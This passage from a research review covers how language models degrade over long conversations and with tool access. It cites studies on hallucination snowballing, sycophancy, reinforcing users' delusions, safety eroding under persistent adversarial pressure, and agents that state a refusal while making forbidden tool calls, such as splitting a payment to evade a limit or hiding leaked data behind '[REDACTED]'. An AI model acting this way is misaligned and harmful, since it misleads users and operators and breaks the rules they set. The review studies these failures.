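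They then fine-tuned the models on translations the models had sampled themselves, scoring each complete sentence. Hallucinations on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another, so most remained, while quality on the familiar medical texts barely changed. This is better evidence about training than either earlier study offers, and it explains how exposure bias could look harmless on a familiar test but still matter in use. However, the new training changed how the models were scored as well as the prefixes they were trained on, so part of the gain may have come from scoring whole sentences.

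### Defending a wrong answer

By 2023, widely used models could explain their answers, so an early error could be a wrong answer that the model then justified in the rest of its reply. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 1,500 yes-or-no questions written for the study. The questions take several steps to work out: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working through the steps. GPT-4 was right 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%.

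In a study by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 supported their wrong answers with false details. For example, GPT-4 said that the prime number 9,677 was not prime and factored it as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When the researchers asked about only the false detail in a new session, such as whether 13 divides 9,677, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers called this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would not otherwise make.

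The percentages probably overstate what the models knew. The right answer to these checks was usually "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would have done well on them. Checking a proposed factor is also easier than finding one. Still, a lack of knowledge cannot explain why a model asserts something it rejects a moment later.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. Both then got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Reasoning first made a model less likely to start with a mistake but did not help it recover from one. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

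### Planting errors in the history

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who waited for models to make mistakes, Sinha and colleagues inserted the mistakes themselves so they could vary the number of errors without changing the length of the conversation.

Their task is simple bookkeeping. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the user sends a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge or plan. All but the smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

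A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. One mistake therefore does not make every later turn wrong, and a falling score means that the model is making new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that the score fell as the conversation went on. The two possible reasons were the conversation's growing length and its growing number of errors.

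To separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier errors, the team replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any drop since the first turn must come from length, and any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors.

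Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell steadily as the team planted more errors in that history. Length hurt larger models less, and three open models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning.

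As one remedy, Sinha and colleagues let a Gemma 3 model see only its most recent turns, and it could continue the task for longer as they made this window smaller. A smaller window hides old errors but also shortens the context, so the test does not show how much each contributed. Deleting history works here because the model needs only the last total, but an assistant that had forgotten a customer's allergy would be worse off. Telling models to recheck their totals each turn helped less, partly because the checking used up context space and introduced new arithmetic errors.

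To see whether this happens outside bookkeeping, the team read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks. They judged that the agent was repeating or building on its own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). The team had no versions of these runs with the earlier mistakes corrected to compare against, so the percentages suggest how common the pattern is but don't establish its cause.

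An error can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a list of records and number each reply. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's past replies by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by ten when the check ended, up to 20 steps later. When each new message stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable in a related test where irrelevant text kept disrupting the count. After one reminder, 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

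The model followed Serval's instructions to carry the count forward and correctly added one each time, so Sinha and colleagues would score those turns as correct. But an inherited error can harm a user as much as a new one, since an invoice that starts from the wrong balance is wrong on every line.

### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues got a very different result from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they reply. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

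They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Or the cause may be that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh and sees only its old answers. The team found that the new reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

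In a further test, the Gemma 3 models, which the team only prompted to think step by step, still self-conditioned when their history contained flawed working. Writing out steps is therefore not enough to prevent self-conditioning. But these models differed from the Qwen3 models both in their training and in that they could see their earlier working, so either difference could explain the results. A better test would keep the flawed reasoning in the history of a model trained to reason.

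*Contextual Drag* (2026) tested how a failed attempt in the context affects 11 reasoning models, some open and some proprietary, on eight tasks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. The models did worse, and their new solutions resembled the failed one in structure. Smaller open models lost the most accuracy, but the frontier models also lost some. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was repeatedly asked to improve its own answer, the answer got worse. Labeling the failed attempt as incorrect did not generally solve the problem.

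So a model trained to reason can still be misled by its own mistakes. The contrast fits the second explanation better, because the models did well when they saw only old answers and less well when they saw a whole failed attempt. But the tasks also differ. In the running-sum task, a model can ignore its earlier replies and add up the user's words again, whereas a model asked to improve a draft has reason to start from it. In practice, a developer faces this difference when choosing whether an agent keeps a short record of results or all its old reasoning in view.

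### Fabrications in larger models

The planted errors so far were mostly wrong numbers or failed solutions. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti reported that false statements in long factual answers multiply faster in larger models. The study covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, all answering without a reasoning step. A Claude model with web search split the answers into single claims and checked whether it could find support for each. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed over the course of an answer.

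The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long answers. Chakrabarti reports the starting rate and its relative rise, and the final rate is calculated from these. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it is 11.1% × 2.528, or about 28%. The last column gives the fitted trend as odds, the ratio of unsupported to supported claims.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Odds multiply by |
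|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 3.1 |

The largest model decays fastest in relative terms, and its accuracy also falls more in absolute terms, by 17 percentage points compared with 9 for the smallest model. But it is still more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest model is at the beginning. Part of the relative trend is due to arithmetic, because an error rate of 11% can double and one of 63% cannot. Odds have no upper limit, and the relative increase in the odds of an error does not rise steadily with model size above 4 billion parameters.

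The larger model's advantage shrinks more on questions about people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations. The same calculation raises Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims from 45% to about 85%, and the smallest model's from 89% to about 92%. A reader who trusted the end of a long answer to these questions because its opening was accurate would be badly misled.

A claim's position in an answer does not identify the cause of fabrication, since any writer might put well-known facts first and obscure ones last. Chakrabarti also compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one, using only answers that contained both kinds. For Qwen3-0.6B, the next claim was unsupported 80% of the time after an unsupported claim and 74% after a supported one, a ratio of 1.08. Qwen3-8B fabricated less in both cases, at 50% and 29%, but the ratio was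 higher, at 1.71. The odds ratio rises from 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to about 2.3 at 1.7 billion, and then only to 2.4 at 8 billion. Neighboring claims often concern the same obscure matter, so some of this association would exist even if one fabrication never caused another.

To test for a cause, Chakrabarti changed the models' choice of words as they wrote. A larger model from the same family ran alongside and supplied its own probabilities. For each candidate token x, let δ(x) be the logarithm of the smaller model's probability minus the logarithm of the larger one's, and μ its average. Where the larger model strongly favored a token that the smaller one underrated, the program replaced the smaller model's probabilities p(x) with

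q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The squared term makes tokens less likely if the two models disagree about them by an unusual amount. The program sets ν to keep the average disagreement the same and λ to shrink its spread, typically by half. Chakrabarti proposes that the spread measures the risk of committing to a bad guess.

Over the rest of the answer, this cut the rate of unsupported claims by 35–74% in six models. The smallest cut was in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, from 61% to 39%, and the largest was in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 46% to 12%. Widening the spread did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so their gains did not come from just any disturbance to the text.

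The method needs a stronger model to decide when to intervene and to flag tokens that look suspicious, and the developer of the strongest available model has no such helper. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and so calls the result a ceiling for what such control could achieve. The samples are also small, with 20 to 23 answers for each Qwen3 and OLMo model. Because the program intervened throughout the answer, it could prevent a new fabrication directly, whether or not an earlier one would have caused it.

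A second version of the experiment intervened only on the words between one fabrication and the next, and prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications. But Chakrabarti had selected answers that contained a second fabrication, so any intervention that changed what the model wrote next would have prevented some. By the rates above, about half of Qwen3-8B's claims after a fabrication are supported even without an intervention. The intervention prevented 33–39% of that model's second fabrications, which is no better than one might expect from letting it write the passage again.

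The model's uncertainty jumped at the first fabricated claim and fell back within about one token. When fabrications came one after another, a standard detector, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree, scored the later ones 28–34% lower than the first. Whatever the cause, a monitor based on a model's uncertainty may therefore detect the start of a false passage and miss the rest.

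### Exposure bias or pattern-following

When an experimenter plants errors in a model's history and leaves its weights alone, any difference in the output must come from the changed history. This doesn't show that teacher forcing made the model respond as it did, because every version of the history goes to the same trained model.

Ordinary prediction could produce the same behavior. Suppose three of the first ten totals in a human bookkeeper's ledger are wrong. The eleventh then has a fair chance of being wrong too, because careless bookkeepers tend to stay careless. A model that had learned the distribution of human text perfectly would have no exposure bias in Schmidt's sense, but it would still tend to add errors to a ledger that already had them. The user wants the correct total whatever the history contains, but the most likely next line depends on that history. In that case the errors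 come from using a text predictor to do a job, and have little to do with the model's own output being unfamiliar to it. Sinha and colleagues connect self-conditioning to in-context learning, the useful ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

If models are following patterns, it should matter little who made the mistake. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had already appeared in the conversation, some from the user and some attributed to the model. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The rate expected by chance is about 33% when the context contains one of three possible wrong answers, and higher when it contains several. The experimenters picked the mistakes attributed to the model at random from the options, so they were often not mistakes the model was inclined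 to make. Seeing an answer in the context also made the models more confident, even when the answer was wrong.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds something similar in tool use. In six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call made the same call more likely, even though it was marked as a failure. Between 71% and 91% of the increase came from the call simply appearing in the context. The failure mark raised the probability slightly further when it should have lowered it. Models this small may be bad at understanding feedback, but a tendency to copy accounts for most of the effect.

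Copying also complicates the planted-error method. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the final step of a worked solution, which stated the answer, cut a model's accuracy from 82% to 29%. Corrupting the step before it, which contained the supporting reasoning, had no measurable effect. An experiment that plants a wrong answer may therefore measure how readily a model repeats an answer it can see, and reveal little about how it handles a flawed argument.

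Exposure bias specifically predicts that a model should cope worse with errors peculiar to its own writing than with equally serious errors common in human text. Testing this would require prefixes matched for length and number of errors. A more direct test would train two copies of a model toward the same goal, one on reference prefixes and the other on prefixes it generated itself, and then insert the same errors into the text each copy has to continue.

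If pattern-following is the main cause, the effect may extend beyond arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to the way a model's personality can drift over a long conversation, in this case toward a personality that makes mistakes. A reply that flatters the user or an action taken without permission also becomes part of the history, and could make the next one more likely. A small change to their experiment could test this: replacing the planted wrong totals with examples of such behavior while keeping the conversation the same length.

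## Tests that compare single prompts with conversations

In most planted-error experiments, the user's messages follow a script. Real users react to what the model writes, correcting a wrong answer or building on a flattering one. Each reply therefore matters both in itself and because it influences the next message the model must answer.

### One choice or many

Single-turn training leaves out that second effect. In the general form of InstructGPT's bandit set-up, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes, a whole reply y to a prompt x is one action with one reward r. Training looks for the replies that maximize

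E[ r(x, y) ]

where E is the average over prompts and replies. In the sequential view, which *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) sets out, the state xₕ at turn h is the whole dialogue so far. The model replies with yₕ, the user answers with uₕ, and the next state is

xₕ₊₁ = (xₕ, yₕ, uₕ)

If every turn earns a reward, the goal over H turns is to maximize E[ Σₕ r(xₕ, yₕ) ]. A reply can then be worth giving because of the message it prompts.

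Suppose a user types "Write to my landlord about the deposit." Of the users who send this, 60% want their deposit back and 40% want to pay it in installments. A letter with the right purpose is worth 1, one with the wrong purpose is worth 0, and each extra exchange subtracts 0.05. A confident letter asking for the money back is therefore worth 0.6 on average. If the model instead asks what the user wants, a rater who sees only that reply gives it 0 because it contains no letter. Single-turn training therefore favors the letter.

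If the conversation runs for one more turn, the user can say that the letter was wrong and the model can revise it. If the revision is right half the time, opening with the letter is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.78. If the model instead asks a question first and then writes the right letter 95% of the time, that opening is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Asking first is better here only because the model fixes just half of its wrong letters. If it could fix more than 80% of them, guessing would be the better opening.

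Zhang (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspects that models answer ambiguous requests too readily because raters judge replies only on the preceding conversation. The paper instead simulates the turns that would follow each reply and labels the reply by their outcome. On a measure of how well answers covered the different readings of a question, models trained on these labels scored 5% higher than models trained on the usual ones. Because the two kinds of training differed in how they labeled replies, this modest gain is evidence about the reward but little evidence about how models handle unfamiliar conversation histories.

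Single-turn training can also use long conversations. According to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), developers commonly take a recorded conversation, treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt, and train the model only on that last reply. The current model did not generate the earlier replies in these conversations. In use, the history contains the model's own replies and the user's responses to them, so it can differ from the histories used in training. This is the same covariate shift that occurs in imitation learning.

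### Requests that arrive in pieces

Researchers can measure how well models recover from an early mistake. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces that together carried the same information. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the remaining facts one at a time. If the melting is mentioned last, the model may already have answered three hours and must correct that to five.

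GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing whichever fit the conversation. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary math problems, captioning tables and summarizing sets of about twenty documents. The experiment covered fifteen models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction in each format.

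Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. The average drop was 39%, measured relative to each model's score on the complete instruction. A control put the same pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, and there the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1's scores are typical:

| Task | Complete instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces turn by turn |
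|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The turn-by-turn format even gave models an advantage, because they could try several times and the conversation ended as soon as they answered correctly.

Laban and Hayashi split the loss into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly became erratic and lost little ability.

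For four of the six tasks, though, this split is less informative than it seems, because each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only six runs, its aptitude stays at 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. Any moderate fall in the success rate will therefore look like a loss of reliability. The split does show that the models could often still solve the problem, which is evidence against missing ability as the main cause.

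In further tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed worse as soon as an instruction was split in two, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference, so the number of turns is not the main problem. Neither model got worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because new sentences did not invalidate the earlier translation. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions that the model could later mistake for the user's requirements.

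The most informative variant added a final message that restated every piece. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces in a single opening message. Nearly half the loss remained even though the final message contained everything the model needed. The remaining difference was the conversation before that message, including the model's own earlier attempts. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites related work in which deleting all of an assistant's earlier turns sometimes did not harm the conversation, and suggests that models rely too heavily on their past mistakes, much as they do in self-conditioning.

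### Unclear intent or a misleading history

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models instead fail because they misread what users want. People express themselves briefly and in their own ways, and a model that cannot tell what a particular user means falls back on what an average user would want. On their account, the model is able to do the task but misunderstands what the user is asking for.

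They reran the four right-or-wrong tasks, mostly with newer models, and put the pieces of each instruction in a fixed, logical order. GPT-5.2 still fell from 92.7% on complete instructions to 48.5% when they came in pieces. Then they added a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful single prompts. With the mediator, GPT-5.2 scored 72.6%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 60.8% to 81.9%, so each model recovered somewhat more than half of what it had lost. A memory system that stored and retrieved facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini's score to only 56.5%, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

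However, the mediator both clarifies the request and hides the old conversation, because the model that does the task receives only the rewritten request. One of the mediator's system-generated rules is to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's. The gain could therefore come from clarifying the user's intent or from removing the model's own wrong answers, which may have been misleading it. Laban and Hayashi's restated version clarifies the request but keeps the history, and its partial success suggests that both explanations matter. A cleaner test would compare sending the mediator's request at the end of the original conversation with sending it alone.

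Neither study varies how a model was trained, so neither can show that training is the cause. Liu and colleagues argue that early guessing is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. This explanation fits the landlord example, but they don't test it.

They also argue that better training alone could not close the gap, because the information needed to identify the user's intent is missing from the conversation. That may be true of many real chats, but in this test the user has supplied every piece by the last turn. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also closed most of the gap by training, using a model that saw the complete instruction as the teacher for a copy of itself that saw the pieces. Across four model families with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

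Each model was its own teacher, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed. This is the best evidence here that the failure comes from the gap between single prompts and conversations. It doesn't show which feature of the original training caused that gap, because practice on piecemeal requests could either make up for a lack of such practice or undo a habit of answering immediately that the model had learned from the reward.

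### Agreement under pressure

Unlike a wrong database query, which is an ordinary error, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth) goes against what developers intend. In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues tested eight recent models for sycophancy in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A language model played the user, following a plan for each message but adapting to the tested model's replies, and another model then judged the whole conversation. In one example, a team lead with no evidence wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose.

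In the 390 sycophancy scenarios, Grok 4.6 failed in 26% of conversations, GPT-6-Astra in 27%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 49% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. For each failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply, and the share rose to 17%, 20%, 26% and 31% over the next four replies. Of the most severe failures, 1% were in the first reply. About 47% of all the conversations failed, but only about 3% had their clearest failure in the first reply, the only one a single-turn test would include.

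Several features of the test make failures appear toward the end of the conversation. The judge quotes the clearest failure, so a model may have started failing a turn or two earlier. The most commonly broken rule forbids abandoning a sound position under pressure, which a model can hardly do before there has been any pressure. A model can break a rule about first judgments without pressure, and 17% of that rule's quoted failures came in the first reply. The scenarios were also hard by design. Pulipaka and colleagues built two candidates for each configuration, and if a DeepSeek model failed on just one, they kept that one.

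A second set of runs helps to rule out a lack of ability as the cause of the failures. With a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate fell from 64% to 7% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27% to 3%. The weights, scenarios and number of turns were the same, so the models were able to maintain their positions through all five replies. The prompt also made Gemini ignore or misrepresent users' feelings more often, in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%.

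This pattern fits a training gap, in which models learned to be accurate on opening messages but not to stay accurate under pressure. It fits a bad reward equally well. If raters had mildly preferred agreement, a model might resist weak pressure to agree in the first message and yield to stronger pressure in the fourth. A counterpart to Laban and Hayashi's bulleted list could distinguish these explanations by putting all of the user's arguments and appeals in one opening message. If the models agreed just as often, the pressure would be responsible rather than the turns.

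### Delusion and distress

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) controlled for conversation length in *Lost in Delusion*. They wrote 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions, and a language model played each user in two versions of a 16-turn conversation. In both versions, the user grew steadily more distressed, and the last four turns raised a risk of harm. In only one version was the distress tied to a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission. Length and the planned course of the distress were the same in both, so neither can easily explain a difference between the versions.

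Of the six models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed delusional content in fewer than 5% of their turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53–61%. In the last four turns, one of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to help in 37% of its replies in the version without a delusion and in 8% in the version with one. When asked to rate the user's distress before replying, all the models gave similar ratings in both versions, so OLMo-3-7B had not overlooked the distress.

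In the conversations with delusions, models with longer runs of accepting the user's premises directed the user to help less often (a correlation of −0.44). Aquilina and colleagues call this pattern "narrative debt" and propose that each accepted premise makes it harder for the model to step out of the story. In the conversations without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26), presumably because a model can accept what a distressed person says and still recommend help.

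They offer this as a hypothesis, and the correlation alone cannot confirm it. A model that is poor at handling delusions will accept more delusional premises and also recommend help less often, even if accepting the premises has no effect on whether it recommends help. An experiment based on the planted-error design could settle the question by taking one conversation, replacing the model's accepting replies with ones that gently disagree, and checking how the model responds at the moment of risk.

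Long conversations don't seem to affect all models in the same way. Over the same 16 turns, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 directed users to help more often when a delusion was present. Aquilina and colleagues think the difference between models may come from training data that reward comforting a person without endorsing the belief, but the companies' models differ in many other ways.

### Persistence over fifty replies

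In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that the share of safe replies fell steeply in much longer conversations. They gave three open models two requests that a model should not simply fulfill, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe replies at three points.

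| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A curve like this can fall even if the model's chance of starting to give unsafe replies stays the same throughout a conversation. If that chance were 10% at each reply and the model never went back to refusing, 53% of sixth replies would be safe, and fewer than 1% of fifty-first replies would be. The measured percentages are much higher, so either the models sometimes go back to refusing or some conversations are much less likely than others to lead to unsafe replies.

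Salmani and Lewis found one piece of evidence that conversation history affects a model's replies. As the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the model's replies became less safe. If the latest message alone determined the reply, the replies should have become safer too. But a user can send a harmless-looking follow-up to get more of something harmful that the model has already begun to provide. Salmani and Lewis say they have not isolated length as the cause, because repetition, the user's accumulated messages and the model's concessions all increase as the conversation gets longer. The study used only two requests and one classifier, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

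### More chances and simulated users

A model has more chances to fail in a conversation with five replies than in a single reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models for behavior such as flattery, pretending to be human and offering to replace human company, using messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks on 969 opening messages, some of them rewritten. It failed 20.1% on 229 longer conversations, where one bad reply anywhere was enough to fail a check. If each reply had an independent 13.8% chance of failing a check, two replies would produce at least one failure 26% of the time. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that Grok behaved worse as conversations went on.

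The models' ranking on opening messages largely carried over to the longer conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A single-turn test can therefore help show which models behave better, though not for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to fourteenth, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in conversations.

Most of the other studies rely on simulated users, whose own tendencies can affect the results. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated each user by having GPT-5-nano imitate a real person based on five of their Reddit posts. Over 34 turns with GPT-5, Llama and Qwen models, delusion-related language increased when the posts came from people who often wrote about such experiences, and held steady or declined for a comparison group. GPT-5-nano could have produced part of that increase by elaborating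 on its own earlier messages. The chatbot's replies also contributed, because adjusting them to the current level of delusional language made the increase considerably smaller.

Simulation can also make a test too easy. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user always supplied every missing fact and never gave up in frustration, and they believe their results understate the problem for real users. Huang and colleagues avoided simulation by replaying recorded conversations up to each user message and having the tested model write the next reply. The messages are real, but users wrote them in response to ChatGPT, so the tested model's replies cannot change what the user does next.

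## Tests that compare chat with tool use

A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can move money or delete a file before anyone has read its output.

To give a model a tool, the developer's program adds a description to the prefix that states the tool's name and the details it needs. The model can then write a tool call, a short structured line such as transfer(2000, "Supplier B"). The program recognizes this line, carries out the operation and adds the result to the prefix. A refusal and a tool call are both strings of tokens, and one output can contain both.

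### Refusing and refraining

Suppose a firm lets a model pay its bills, under a rule that no transfer may exceed $1,000. An employee asks it to send a supplier $2,000. The model writes that it can't send the money because the amount is over the limit, but in the same output it calls the transfer tool for $2,000. The program doesn't compare the message with the call, so it shows the employee the refusal and sends the money.

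Refusal training on chat raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful request x. Once the model has tools, the prefix also contains the tool descriptions d, and the model can respond with a tool call a. Safety now depends on p(a | x, d), which training without tools never adjusted directly. This probability may still be low if the model learned something general about harmful requests, but the training doesn't guarantee that. The model also has to refrain from harmful calls throughout the run, and a small risk at each step adds up, as it does with ordinary errors.

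### The same request with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two open models in a simulated bank whose rules set a $1,000 limit and forbade splitting a payment to get around it. The models received each request without tools, with a transfer tool while the bank blocked forbidden payments, and with the same tool while the bank let them through. The team could then count separately how often a model's words broke the rules, how often it attempted a forbidden payment and how often one went through.

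In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model declined and cited the limit. With tools, it sent $1,000 twice in the permissive bank and tried to send the full amount in the blocking bank.

Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules. Mistral 7B did so in 18% of replies to requests that needed arithmetic, 18% of replies to emergencies and 2% of replies to claims of special authority. The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden payment when it had tools.

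| Request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Part of the difference between chat and tool use is true by definition, since a model without a transfer tool cannot make a transfer. But Llama followed the rules when it replied only in words and broke them in most plain requests when it had tools, so it probably knew the rules. Mistral's rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools.

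On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden payment in 82% of runs in the blocking bank and completed one in 41% of runs in the permissive bank. Yu and colleagues treat the difference as misbehavior that guardrails hide, but the figures come from separate runs, and the permissive bank had no guardrail to stop an attempt. The prompts were identical and the models always chose their most probable token, so the first call should have been the same in both banks. Yu and colleagues don't explain why the rates differ.

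Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model both refused a request and made a forbidden tool call. They tested six commercial and open models with tools for work such as handling patient records, using prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. When the system prompt instead included an instruction to check that an action was authorized, the rates ranged from 1% to 31%. In some runs GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user while passing the real personal details to a tool.

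They scored the message that came after the tool calls. In some of these runs, the model may therefore have looked up the records and then declined to pass them on. That is a better outcome than a leak, but the lookup was already forbidden. The study also has no condition without tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched versions of 384 harmful requests, one in chat and one with tools. With tools, the models made unsafe calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they refused in chat. This share did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The requests with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the two conditions differed in wording as well as tool access.

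Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models in steps from plain chat to tool use, keeping the harmful request the same and changing the instructions around it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in plain chat and 96% when the system prompt described it as an agent but gave it no tools. It refused 55% when it could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in words, and 10% when told to act. All eight models refused less when told to act than in plain chat, by 16 to 84 percentage points. Showing the tools accounted for 23–62% of the drop, depending on the model.

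Rodríguez and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that separated harmful from harmless chat requests. The same pattern also separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when the models had tools, but at the same strength of this signal, a model with tools was less likely to refuse. Gupta and colleagues restored a similar internal signal to its level in chat. This prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four of their five models and 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B. It did so mostly, and in Gemma almost entirely, by stopping the models from using any tool.

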